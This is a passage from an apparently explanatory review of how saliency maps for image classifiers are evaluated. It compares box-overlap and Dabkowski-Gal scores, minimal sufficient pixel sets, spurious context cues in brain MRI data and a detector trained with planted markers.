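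Both Dabkowski-Gal scores are much worse here than on the held-out photographs. If the ResNet-50 had been trained on the held-out photographs, it would have recognised small crops of them unusually well, which would favour smaller masks. The size of the trade-off may therefore be different on new photographs.

### Choosing the best mask by its box

Phang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of mask address different notions of saliency. A fixed-classifier mask is meant to show which regions matter most to that classifier, while a many-classifier mask is meant to show every region that could matter to some classifier. The many-classifier mask may therefore be inadequate for interpreting a particular classifier. In the doubled images, for example, it would mark the right half even for a classifier that uses only the left.

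Even so, they used localisation error to choose the best version at each stage of their study. This favours masks that cover more of the image than a single classifier needs. If one classifier identifies a dog's breed from its face and another from its body, a mask covering both passes the box test, but a mask covering only the face fails, even though it is accurate for the first classifier.

In the first stage of the study, Phang and colleagues compared six versions, each trained with a single goal. A many-classifier version had the lowest localisation error, 34.0%, and a Dabkowski-Gal score of 0.17. The two best Dabkowski-Gal scores, 0.09 and 0.14, belonged to fixed-classifier versions with localisation errors of 41.2% and 39.8%. Someone selecting by the Dabkowski-Gal score would therefore have continued with a fixed-classifier version instead.

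Phang and colleagues tried many combinations of penalties on the size and roughness of the masks and kept the best, so the annotated boxes helped determine how large even the fixed-classifier masks became. The fixed-classifier mask that covers 35.5% of the image is therefore not necessarily the one that best isolates the evidence.

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, tested the best many-classifier masks from this study on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Of the five earlier methods tested, these masks had the best insertion score, 0.75, but the worst Dabkowski-Gal score, −0.27, where lower is better. A map of random noise scored −0.35, and a smooth blob in the centre of every image scored −0.97, better than all five methods.

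Gupta and colleagues checked whether the blob benefited from centred objects by making a second dataset from a random corner of each photograph. The blob's score worsened to 0.46, while most of the other methods tied at −0.25, so centred objects probably explain its earlier lead.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the masks from Phang and colleagues' model are the same for every class. In a photograph of elephants and zebras, the maps for "elephant" and "zebra" both contain all the animals. Phang and colleagues withheld the class from their masking networks because users often want an explanation without knowing the right answer. The resulting map can show where the recognisable objects are, but not which evidence supports which class.

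### The same masks, ranked in opposite orders

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, measured a much larger disagreement. They trained a network to produce a separate mask for each class and compared it with five other methods. For each photograph, they merged the masks of all the classes present. They scored the merged mask by its IoU with the annotated object masks and by a version of the Dabkowski-Gal score that uses the average mask value as the area and adds up the probabilities of all the classes present.

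These are the results for VGG-16 on 210 photographs from PASCAL VOC:

| Mask | IoU with object masks (%) | Adapted Dabkowski-Gal score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated object masks | 100 | −0.98 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's objective | 39.9 | −0.31 |
| Stalder and colleagues | 38.0 | −1.32 |
| Extremal perturbations | 35.0 | −0.77 |
| Whole image | 33.7 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.8 | −1.41 |
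| RISE | 28.6 | −0.82 |
| iGOS++ | 24.1 | −1.88 |
| Empty mask | 0 | −0.85 |

Extremal perturbations and iGOS++ both search for a mask for each photograph, and iGOS++ looks for one that works both when the region is kept and when it is removed. Of the six methods, iGOS++ has the worst IoU and the best Dabkowski-Gal score. Masks trained with Dabkowski and Gal's objective, which Stalder and colleagues adapted to their own network, have the best IoU and the worst Dabkowski-Gal score. The study repeated the comparison with ResNet-50 and on COCO, for four combinations of classifier and dataset in all. These rankings held in every combination, except that Dabkowski and Gal's objective came second on IoU in one.

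The simple masks in the table show how each score can mislead. A mask covering the whole image gets a higher IoU than Grad-CAM, RISE or iGOS++, and an empty mask gets a better Dabkowski-Gal score than RISE. The empty mask scores well because its area term is the lowest possible, −3.0, and VGG-16 still assigns the right classes a typical combined probability of about 0.12 when given a blank image. It scores almost as well as the annotated object masks, which three of the six methods beat. In Dabkowski and Gal's 2017 comparison, by contrast, the annotated boxes scored best.

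Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that the Dabkowski-Gal score can favour very small masks, that IoU can favour very large ones, and that a correct map may cover an animal's face instead of its whole body. They still recommend reporting both scores. They say the Dabkowski-Gal score puts their own method at a disadvantage because the method is meant to include regions that are less important but still significant.

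The two scores can also improve together. KC and Zhang (2021), in *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations*, changed the classifier instead of the saliency method. They trained a ResNet-50 on bird photographs with separate penalties on its sensitivity to pixels inside and outside the annotated box. The Dabkowski-Gal score of its gradient maps improved from 0.466 with ordinary training to 0.283 with the penalties. The share of photographs with both a correct class and a good enough box rose from 23.6% to 34.3%.

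This doesn't contradict the trade-off that Phang and colleagues measured for a given classifier. KC and Zhang's training also made the classifier more accurate, and both of their measures depend on how well it recognises the birds. Both measures can therefore improve even if the boxes stay the same.

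## How small a sufficient region can be

Most of the masks in the previous section were smooth and covered a third or more of the photograph, partly because of how researchers trained and selected them. A search that chooses individual pixels can find much smaller sufficient regions. Some of these contain no recognisable part of the object, so it is unclear whether they explain anything.

### Pictures with 95% of their pixels missing

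Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for sufficient input subsets. These are sets of pixels that keep the class probability above a chosen threshold when the dataset's average value replaces every other pixel. Each set must also be minimal, meaning no smaller set of pixels inside it would be sufficient. A minimal set isn't always the smallest one, since the same picture may contain a minimal set of 40 pixels and another of 25 elsewhere.

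A program finds these subsets by backward selection. It masks each remaining pixel in turn to measure how far the probability falls, then permanently masks the pixel whose masking lowers the probability least. It repeats this until the whole picture is masked, then restores the pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches the threshold.

Carter and colleagues first tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as "airplane" and "bird". With a 99% threshold, the subsets for three networks averaged between 2.2% and 2.5% of the picture, or about 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels.

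They then kept the 5% of pixels that backward selection removed last and set the rest to zero. These are the accuracies for one of the networks, ResNet18, and for new networks of the same design that they trained on such reduced pictures:

| Pixels shown | Network trained on whole pictures (%) | Network trained on reduced pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2 | – |
| Selected 5% | 94.8 | 95.0 |
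| Random 5% | 10.1 | 51.3 |

The original network classified the selected 5% almost as accurately as whole pictures, and with slightly more confidence. It classified a random 5% no better than chance.

Four people then tried to classify 100 of the reduced pictures. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels kept, 40.0% with 30% kept and 68.2% with half kept, compared with about 94% for people looking at whole pictures. Carter and colleagues take this as evidence that the selected pixels contain little that a person would recognise as the object. But part of the difficulty may come from the scattered holes, which make a tiny picture hard to read even when half of it remains.

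They call the networks' behaviour overinterpretation, which means finding strong evidence for a class in pixels that look meaningless to people. They argue that these pixels contain real statistical patterns in the dataset, because new networks trained only on such pixels reached 95.0% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way.

The new networks may also have used the positions of the selected pixels, which could reveal the first network's answer because the program chose them to support it. Carter and colleagues based the selection on the predicted class to keep the true label out of it, but the prediction matched the true label about 95% of the time. An existing ResNet18, trained separately on whole pictures, was only 25.8% accurate on the selected pixels. The pixels were therefore sufficient for the first network but usually not for another network of the same design.

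### Sufficient pixels at the edge of the photograph

An ImageNet photograph sized for the Inception v3 network has 89,401 pixels, and testing them one at a time would take about four billion runs of the classifier. Carter and colleagues therefore used gradients to choose 100 pixels to mask at each step. With a threshold of 90%, the sufficient subsets averaged 9.1% of the image.

Many of the pixels lay outside the object. In a photograph of a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and in a photograph of a giant panda, they included bamboo. The subsets for a traffic light and a street sign consisted of sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the pixels were concentrated along the borders.

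The border pattern may come partly from the search method. When Carter and colleagues also used the gradient version on CIFAR-10, it selected more pixels near the edges than the one-at-a-time version. They argue that both versions check every subset against the network, so the border pixels are sufficient even if other pixels would also have worked.

Subset size also varied by class, averaging 1.1% of the image for "bearskin" (a tall fur hat) and 40.0% for "English foxhound". Three of the five classes with the largest subsets were dog breeds, so a small patch of the face isn't always enough for a network to identify a breed.

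Carter and colleagues argue that if a network relies on the table to recognise a pizza, a faithful saliency method should mark the table. They warn that methods designed to produce sensible-looking maps could hide this reliance. A score based on the pizza's bounding box could hide it too, because it would penalise the accurate map for marking the table.

The Dabkowski-Gal score would also penalise a region whose pixels are scattered along all four borders, because the rectangle that contains them covers the whole image. The score is based on the idea of a smallest sufficient region, but it rewards a small region only if its pixels lie close together.

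### How ReX searches for a minimal set

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) uses a different criterion. Its minimal sufficient pixel set must give the same top class as the whole image when every other pixel is set to a fixed baseline value, but that class doesn't have to reach any particular probability.

They find these sets with ReX, a program that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. It needs only the classifier's answers and works as follows:

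1. Split the image at random into four parts.
2. Mask every combination of parts and run the classifier on each altered image.
3. Record which combinations keep the top class, and divide responsibility for the class among the parts.
4. Split the parts in the successful combinations into smaller ones and test those in the same way.
5. Repeat from new random splits, 20 times by default, and rank all the pixels by their responsibility.
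6. Start from a blank image and add pixels in that order until the original class comes out on top.

Responsibility measures how much a pixel contributes to the outcome. Its exact value is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group of pixels that includes this one and changes the class when removed together, with every pixel in the group needed for the change. A pixel whose removal alone changes the class has a responsibility of 1. If the class changes only when two particular other pixels are removed as well, the pixel's responsibility is 1/3. ReX estimates these values because computing them exactly would take too long.

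Finding an exactly minimal set is also impractical. A set covering 5% of a 224-by-224 image has about 2,500 pixels, and so about 2^2500 subsets. One run of the classifier can show that the set is sufficient, but proving that it is minimal means ruling out every smaller subset. No efficient method can do this for all classifiers unless P = NP, an unproven conjecture that would make many hard problems easy. The sets ReX finds are always sufficient with the baseline it used, but only approximately minimal.

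### The same photographs, different classifiers

Kelly and colleagues ran ReX with the same settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 15 classifiers. The table shows one classifier from each of the five families they tested. The averages cover the 500 photographs for which they had the correct labels.

| Classifier | All (% of image) | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 Huge v1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
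| EVA Giant | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| ViT Large | 9.9 | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4 | 13.0 | 15.5 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 26.5 |

The sets for Inception-ResNet V2 are five times as large as those for ConvNext-V2 Huge v1, although the photographs and the search procedure are the same. A large map may therefore be accurate for one classifier but include more than the smallest sufficient region for another.

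The sets also lie in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes, so identical sets score 1. Among the most accurate classifiers of each family, the average ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, masks from repeated searches on the same classifier had an average IoU of about 0.6, but masks from two different classifiers had an IoU of only 0.13, a gap too large for random variation in the search to explain.

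Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, or that some classifiers may handle mostly blank images better than others. Inception-ResNet V2 may need a quarter of the image because the blank area interferes with its classification. If so, its large sets don't show that it uses more of an intact photograph than other classifiers do.

The search method also affects the size of the region. For Inception v3, sufficient sets averaged 23.9% of the image in Kelly and colleagues' experiment but 9.1% in Carter and colleagues', even though the latter required a probability of 90%, which is stricter than requiring the top class. The photographs differed, and Carter and colleagues used only ones that the network already classified with at least 90% confidence. Their search could also pick scattered pixels anywhere in the image, while ReX starts from large blocks.

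In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show how the saliency method and the classifier together affect the size of a sufficient region. They added pixels in the order given by a saliency map until the class ranked first. With Grad-CAM's order, this took an average of about 2,600 pixels (5% of a 224-by-224 image) for ResNet50 but about 30,500 (61%) for Swin_t, a transformer. With ReX's order, about 4% was enough on average across three classifiers. The large sets for Swin_t therefore reflect how Grad-CAM ranks pixels on that network more than how much of the image the network needs.

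The results of the two studies conflict for misclassified images. For all 15 of Kelly and colleagues' classifiers, the sets were larger for misclassified photographs, by an estimated 2.6% of the image. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found that misclassified pictures had smaller subsets at every threshold. The datasets, networks and criteria all differ, so it is hard to say which difference causes the reversal. Kelly and colleagues propose using the size of the set to flag likely errors, but a user would first have to find out whether larger or smaller sets indicate errors for their own classifier.

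### Several sufficient regions in one photograph

A single minimal set can also leave out other sufficient evidence. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) extends ReX to find several sets in one image. In a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket", two of the sets include part of the racket. A third shows part of the player's shorts, and the network's confidence in the label is slightly higher for this set (0.25) than for the other two (about 0.23). A user who saw only one of the racket sets would not learn that part of the shorts is also sufficient.

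Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into 49 patches and searched for multiple minimal combinations that kept at least 90% of the original class probability. Their beam search started from the most salient patches, tried adding others to each, and kept only the most promising combinations. In 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the area, were enough. Choosing patches by Grad-CAM's ranking achieved this for only about half of the photographs.

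It is less clear how often one photograph has several separate regions. Shitole and colleagues report an average of nearly two per photograph when the regions may not share a patch. That is hard to reconcile with their report, from the same search (their widest), that 79% of photographs have only one region and 15% have two, which would put the average closer to 1.2. When the regions may share one patch, 59% of photographs still have only one. Any search of this kind can miss regions, so the true number of regions per photograph may be higher.

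The method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* marks only one or a few strawberries in an image of a basket of them. The paper says this is "not a limitation", which is right if the user wants to know which pixels are enough. But when the strawberries look alike, the choice among them is largely arbitrary, and two equally correct maps may have no pixels in common.

Matching a bounding box favours the fuller map of the dog, but it may not favour the fuller map of the strawberries. If every strawberry has its own annotated box, a map of one strawberry can pass the localisation test, while a map of the whole basket produces one large rectangle that may not match any of the boxes. An object mask covering all the strawberries would favour the fuller map.

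### What counts as sufficient

The tennis player's shorts are a sufficient region only if it is enough for a class to rank first, even with a probability of 0.25, and researchers disagree about whether it is. Suppose a classifier gives "peacock" a probability of 0.8 on a whole photograph and 0.5 on a small region, where it is still the top class. The region is sufficient under Kelly and colleagues' rule but not under Shitole and colleagues' rule, which requires a probability of at least 0.72.

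The results can reverse when the classifier assigns a lower probability to the class on the whole photograph. If "peacock" has a probability of 0.30 there, the 90% rule requires only 0.27. A region on which "peacock" gets 0.28 and "quail" gets 0.35 passes that rule, but the top-class rule rejects it because "quail" has the higher probability.

Chockler and colleagues object to the 90% rule for this reason. They say that a rule based on a probability threshold can accept thousands of regions for one image, and that with a low enough threshold any combination of patches would count. This objection is strong for low thresholds and for photographs the classifier is unsure about, but weaker when the classifier is confident. If the original probability is above 0.56, 90% of it is more than 0.5, so the class must still rank first.

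The top-class rule also has a weakness, because it can accept a region that is hard to regard as the reason for the original answer. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet50 labels a photograph "washbasin" with a probability of 0.60. The sufficient set keeps "washbasin" as the top class with a probability of only 0.04, which is possible because the remaining probability is spread over 999 other classes.

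Kelly and Chockler say that low probabilities can lead to poor explanations, so they add an optional minimum probability, set as a share of the original. A region then has to keep the class on top and retain, for example, 90% of its original probability. This combination rejects both the quail and the faint washbasin. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, still use the 90% rule alone to find several sufficient regions in each bird photograph, which they then translate into named parts such as the head, wing and beak.

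### Whether completeness restores the rest of the dog

Kelly and Chockler also address the evidence that a sufficient region leaves out. They call a set of pixels necessary if removing it changes the top class, and complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. In both cases the set must be minimal. To find a complete set, their program goes down ReX's ranking of pixels, adding them to a blank image and removing them from a copy of the full photograph. It stops when the first image has the original class and the second no longer does.

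Like a destroying region, a complete set for the photograph of three seals has to include evidence from all three faces, and a complete set for the basket of strawberries may have to cover many of the berries.

If covering the dog's face makes the classifier choose another breed, the face alone can be a complete set. If the classifier still chooses the same breed, a complete set must also include enough of the body that covering both changes the answer. Even then, the set needs only the parts of the body that support the breed, so it may leave out much of the dog.

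One of Kelly and Chockler's examples is close to the first case. ResNet50 correctly labels a photograph of a colobus monkey, but when they remove the complete set, its answer changes to "guenon", another kind of monkey. They conclude that the network relies on the muzzle to tell the two apart. The complete set doesn't have to include the rest of the body, which still shows a monkey, because the label is for a particular kind of monkey.

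A set of pixels that is sufficient on a blank background may not be sufficient when a little more of the picture is visible. Kelly and Chockler took such a set from a ladybug photograph and added at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph, which changed the classifier's answer from "ladybug" to "newt". They also define a stricter kind of sufficient set, which must preserve the class no matter which other pixels are visible.

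Their strongest requirement is that a complete set also reproduce the original probability. The program adds what they call adjustment pixels to a complete set until the probabilities match. The resulting sets cover about 53% of the image on average, compared with 4% for sufficient sets. The figure is similar when the program uses rankings from Grad-CAM (59%) or LIME (54%), a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered images.

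These larger sets don't necessarily contain more evidence for the class. In the washbasin photograph, the complete set gives a probability of 0.757, higher than the original 0.60. The program therefore adds pixels that make the network less confident, and the final set covers 82% of the image. Kelly and Chockler don't compare their sets with object outlines, so their results don't show how much of the added area lies on the object.

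A search can also return more of the object if it preserves more than the class. *What Pixels Are Enough?* compares masks that preserve the class probability with masks that preserve the network's internal description of the image. Each mask has a budget that limits how much of the image stays visible. For a small vision transformer and ten photographs, the average budget was 1.7% for the class probability, 8.6% for the network's overall summary of the image, and 6.3% for its separate descriptions of each patch. The masks for the patch descriptions spread across the object because they have to preserve a description of each part as well as the object's class.

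## Brain scans and planted markers: classifiers that use evidence outside the box

Carter and colleagues found sufficient pixels along the borders of photographs, where a box score would count them as errors. The same can happen with medical scans, where a network may identify a disease from the healthy tissue around it. Some researchers have planted the evidence themselves so they know what a correct map should mark.

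### Naming a tumour from the rest of the scan

A widely used collection of brain scans contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, with 708 showing meningiomas, 1,426 gliomas and 930 pituitary tumours. According to *An automated deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI imagery*, the patients were treated in Guangzhou and Tianjin between 2005 and 2010, and the slices show the head from three directions. Radiologists outlined the tumour in every slice. The classifier has to name the type of tumour.

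In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) reached high accuracy on this task without giving the classifier any information about the tumour. They suggest that the radiologists' choice of slices revealed the tumour type. A pituitary tumour, for example, lies at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show it also shows the anatomy of that region.

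Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, tested 44 trained networks on altered scans. They averaged the accuracy over the three tumour types, so guessing would score about 0.33. The networks scored between about 0.80 and 0.93 when only the tissue outside the tumour was visible, but between 0.36 and 0.48 when only the tumour was visible.

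The low scores don't prove that the tumour is uninformative, because the networks had trained on whole scans, which look very different from a small tumour on an empty background. The high scores may also be misleading, because cutting out a tumour along its outline leaves a hole with the tumour's shape and position. Li and Oluwadare made control scans with the hole moved elsewhere, but they don't report the accuracy on them.

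The patient's identity can also be a clue. Every patient in the collection has only one type of tumour, so a network that recognises a patient's anatomy from another slice can infer the tumour type. When Li and Oluwadare let slices from the same patient appear in both the training and test data, accuracy rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. They couldn't tell whether the networks recognised the patients or something else that the slices shared, such as the scanner's characteristics.

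### Training that moves the heat map into the tumour

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used this collection to test a training method called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. The method rewards a network when its Grad-CAM map changes in the same way as the scan, for example by flipping when the scan is flipped.

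For each scan, the program makes a flipped or cropped copy and computes Grad-CAM maps for both versions. It applies the same flip or crop to the first map and compares the result with the second. It also compares it with the maps of the other altered scans in the batch. The penalty is

L = −log( exp(s₀/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) )

where s₀ is the similarity to the map of the same scan, the sum runs over all the scans in the batch, including this one, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. Suppose a batch has three scans, and the similarity is 0.9 for the matching map and 0.3 for the other two. The penalty is 0.47. If the matching map's similarity is also 0.3, the penalty rises to 1.10. The training objective adds a quarter of this penalty to the usual classification loss.

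The maps may move towards the tumour because the penalty discourages maps that look alike for different scans. Tumour position varies between patients, so marking the tumour makes the maps less alike. The penalty does not refer to the tumour, and the network is not given the radiologists' outlines during training. Marking other features that vary between patients could also make the maps less alike.

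Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without the penalty, keeping each patient's slices together so that no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. They repeated this for five divisions of the patients. These are the averages:

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | 93.63 | 94.87 |
| Pointing game (%) | 27.24 | 36.02 |
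| Saliency ratio (%) | 11.17 | 18.01 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IROF (iterative removal of features) resembles the deletion test but removes whole regions. It divides the scan into 70 patches and removes them in order of average saliency. A higher score means the class probability falls faster.

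Both scores based on the tumour outlines clearly improved. The saliency ratio rose by more than half, although 82% of the saliency still lay outside the tumour. Of the three decision-based scores, insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. Someone who reported only the first three rows of the table could have presented the penalty as a way to get better explanations.

The averages also combine opposite changes for different tumours. For meningiomas, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 while insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90. Deletion got worse overall, so it must have worsened for the other two types taken together. For gliomas, insertion improved from 0.81 to 0.92 and IROF fell from 0.42 to 0.39.

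This is weak evidence that faithfulness stayed the same. The overall changes in insertion and deletion are 0.05 each, smaller than the typical variation between the five patient splits, and Akter and colleagues used only one random seed. The two networks are also different classifiers that react differently to missing pixels, so their deletion scores can differ even if their maps are equally faithful. The study does support its narrower claim that better agreement with the outlines doesn't establish that faithfulness improved.

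The study also did not measure whether the penalty made the maps more consistent, as it was meant to. It shows only selected examples of flipped scans. Covering the tumour and comparing how far each network's accuracy fell would have tested reliance on the tumour more directly. If the penalty had taught the network to use the tumour, covering it should reduce accuracy more than it does without the penalty.

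### Three causes of a low score

After ordinary training, the network in this study classified pituitary tumours with 94.87% accuracy, but only 3.21% of the saliency lay inside the tumours. The map may be wrong, it may be too coarse to mark such a small target, or the network may identify these tumours from the surrounding anatomy.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found evidence for the third cause in another collection of brain scans, BRISC 2025. Its pituitary tumours cover 1.41% of the image on average, which is less than one cell of the network's last 8 by 8 feature map. Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the tumour in only 1.3% of cases. Their method scored 7.3% with the coarse layer alone and 27.7% when they added a layer of 30 by 30 cells. Both tests used the same classifier, so its use of context can't explain the difference.

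Gliomas and meningiomas cover similar numbers of cells, 2.47 and 2.98, so coarseness doesn't explain the gap between these two types. To compare them, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues divide the saliency ratio by the share of the image that the tumour covers, and call the result the lift. If a tumour covers 4% of the image and contains 12% of the saliency, its lift is 3. A uniform map has a lift of 1. Their method's median lift was 4.20 for meningiomas and 1.73 for gliomas.

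They suggest that the classifier uses different evidence for meningiomas and gliomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, so the evidence lies largely inside the outline. Gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling outside the outline, which the classifier may use. If so, a correct map of a glioma gets a low score. But the lift would also be low if the method worked less well on gliomas.

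A high score is just as ambiguous, since a map that always highlights the tumour gets a perfect score even if the network uses the surrounding anatomy. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the classifier uses before we look at the map.

### A blue dot on every fire hydrant

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, gave an object detector a false clue and checked whether their saliency maps highlighted it. The detector, YOLOv3, draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and names them. They made the maps with D-RISE, which extends the RISE method to object detectors.

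Like RISE, D-RISE adds up random masks. It weights each one by how closely the detector's best match on the masked photograph resembles the original detection:

similarity = (IoU of the two boxes) × (similarity of the class probabilities) × (confidence that the box contains an object)

If the new box has an IoU of 0.8 with the original, the class probabilities have a similarity of 0.9, and the confidence is 0.5, then the mask's weight is 0.36.

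They added a circular marker to every COCO photograph that contained a fire hydrant or a stop sign. The hydrant marker was a blue dot at the top left corner of the annotated box. They trained the detector on these photographs and then tested it on ordinary ones without markers. Its average precision, a standard score for detectors, fell by 10.96% of its previous value for hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs. The other classes were unaffected.

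They then moved the dot. When it was far enough from the hydrant, the detector could report a hydrant where there was only background. In another photograph, the detector labelled a real hydrant "bottle". When the dot was inside the hydrant's box instead of on its corner, the detector drew a narrower box, so the dot affected the box's edges as well as the label.

The D-RISE map for the false hydrant highlighted the dot. The average map over many hydrant detections also had a bright spot in the top left corner, which could alert a developer who knew nothing about the markers. The evidence for the "bottle" error is less clear, because the paper attributes it in the text to the top of the hydrant looking like a bottle top, but in a caption to the dot.

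A box score would have penalised these maps. Suppose a hydrant's box is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and the marker is a 10-by-10 square centred on one corner of the box, so that a quarter of the marker lies inside. A map that highlights only the marker has a saliency ratio of 0.25 and an IoU below 0.01. If the marker is entirely outside the box, both scores are zero. A map that ignores the marker and fills the hydrant's box scores 1 on both, even though it misses the reason for the detection.

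The real detector relied less on the dots than this. Without them, it lost only about a ninth of its average precision on hydrants, so it had also learned what hydrants look like, and a faithful map should often mark both the hydrant and the dots. Petsiuk and colleagues don't report box scores for the biased detector, but they note that a faithful map of such a model should highlight the context it relies on.

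D-RISE's maps for a detector trained without markers show that it uses context in ordinary photographs too. The detector used ski poles to detect skis, and the area above the annotated box, where the tap usually is, to detect sinks. The annotators hadn't counted the tap as part of the sink. Even so, the highest-scoring pixel in D-RISE's maps fell inside the annotated box 96.56% of the time and on the object's mask 84.58% of the time. A detector can therefore use context and still have maps that do very well in the pointing game, which checks only that one pixel.

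### Pasting dogs into bamboo forests

The hydrant experiment gives examples but no score for comparing saliency methods. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a benchmark on the same principle. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of COCO photographs and pasted them at random positions into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They paired each of ten kinds of object with each of ten kinds of scene and made 1,000 pictures per pair, for a total of 100,000.

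They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. Then they checked what each one used:

| Picture shown | Object classifier (%) | Scene classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Object on grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |
| Scene alone | 9.7 | 95.5 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the same image of a dog in a forest, the object classifier therefore needs the dog, while the scene classifier does not. A good saliency method should give the dog much more saliency when explaining the object classifier than when explaining the scene classifier. The main score is the average saliency of the object's pixels for the object classifier minus their average saliency for the scene classifier.

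A program that finds dogs without using the classifier scores zero, because its map is the same for both classifiers. Grad-CAM had the best score of the saliency methods. TCAV, which measures the importance of a named concept without making a map, scored slightly higher.

Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was. They trained ten scene classifiers, with dogs in every picture of one kind of scene for the first, two kinds for the second, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forests always had a dog. Removing it lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when no other scene had dogs, but only from 95% to 93% when every scene did. Grad-CAM's saliency on the dog fell as the dog became less informative, while guided backprop outlined the dog every time.

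In another test, the researchers adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene hardly changed the classifier's output. Most methods still gave the dog much more saliency than the patch of scene it covered, in over 80% of the pictures. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, but the plain gradient did poorly on the main score. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the test, even when the experimenter knows what the classifier relies on.

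These tests catch only one kind of error, marking something that doesn't matter. The pasted objects also look artificial. Yang and Kim acknowledge that good results may not carry over to real photographs, though they expect a method that fails on these simpler pictures to fail on harder ones too.

In CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes by Arras and colleagues, the background is uninformative, so the evidence has to be on the objects. The objects are also often close together or partly hide one another, which makes it harder for a network to recognise a shape from the empty space around it.

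The benchmark's version of the saliency ratio was still in use in 2026, when Akter and colleagues applied it to the tumour outlines. But the background of the brain scans contains much of the information needed to classify them, so the ratio no longer supports the same conclusion.

### When overlap with the annotation is informative

A box or mask is a fair test for Yang and Kim's object classifier, because it recognises the object without the scene and does no better than chance without the object. If a map for this classifier puts most saliency on the scene, the map is wrong. The brain tumour networks do well without the tumour, so a box or mask isn't a fair test for them. Even for the object classifier, these results don't show that a map should cover the whole object.

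Overlap is also useful when a doctor has to confirm a finding. A heat map over a patient's shoulder doesn't help a radiologist find fluid around the lungs, even if the classifier did use the shoulder. A low score then counts against the classifier and its map together, and the user may not need to know which one caused it.

Faruqui and Dubey (2026) argue in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* that explanations in medicine should agree with clinical reasoning. To train classifiers accordingly, they used chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of disease. For each of seven diseases, they trained networks with a penalty on Grad-CAM saliency outside the boxes. The penalty is the share of the most salient half of the pixels that lies outside every box.

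The penalty doesn't require the map to fill the box. Faruqui and Dubey point out that the boxes are rough and often contain a lot of healthy tissue, so rewarding full coverage would make the maps too diffuse. Their coverage measure therefore counts a box as found if at least 1% of its pixels are salient, which is 100 pixels in a box of 100 by 100.

Ordinary training produced diffuse maps that touched most of the boxes but put much of their saliency outside them. As Faruqui and Dubey raised the penalty's weight from 0.25 to 1, the saliency ratio rose and coverage fell. A doctor who wants to see every suspicious area might therefore prefer a weaker penalty than a doctor who wants few false leads. The share of the most salient pixels inside the boxes also fell, even though the penalty rewards a higher share.

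The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. In the example of fluid around the lungs, the best accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with ordinary training. As the penalty grew, the median accuracy across all the diseases stayed about the same, but the average fell slightly and the results varied more.

Faruqui and Dubey describe the higher ratios as better "spatial faithfulness". But their measures compare the maps only with the radiologists' boxes, so the higher ratios show that the maps became more useful for locating the disease, not that the networks rely on it more. Filling in the boxed area with healthy-looking tissue, as the mammogram study did with lesions, would test that reliance directly.

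## Ranking thirteen saliency methods in 2026

Most comparisons of saliency methods have used convolutional networks. In August 2026, *Does Explainability Transfer?* tested whether the resulting rankings also hold for vision transformers. It compared thirteen saliency methods on eight classifiers: one convolutional network (ResNet-50) and seven that use attention, which lets a transformer's patches exchange information.

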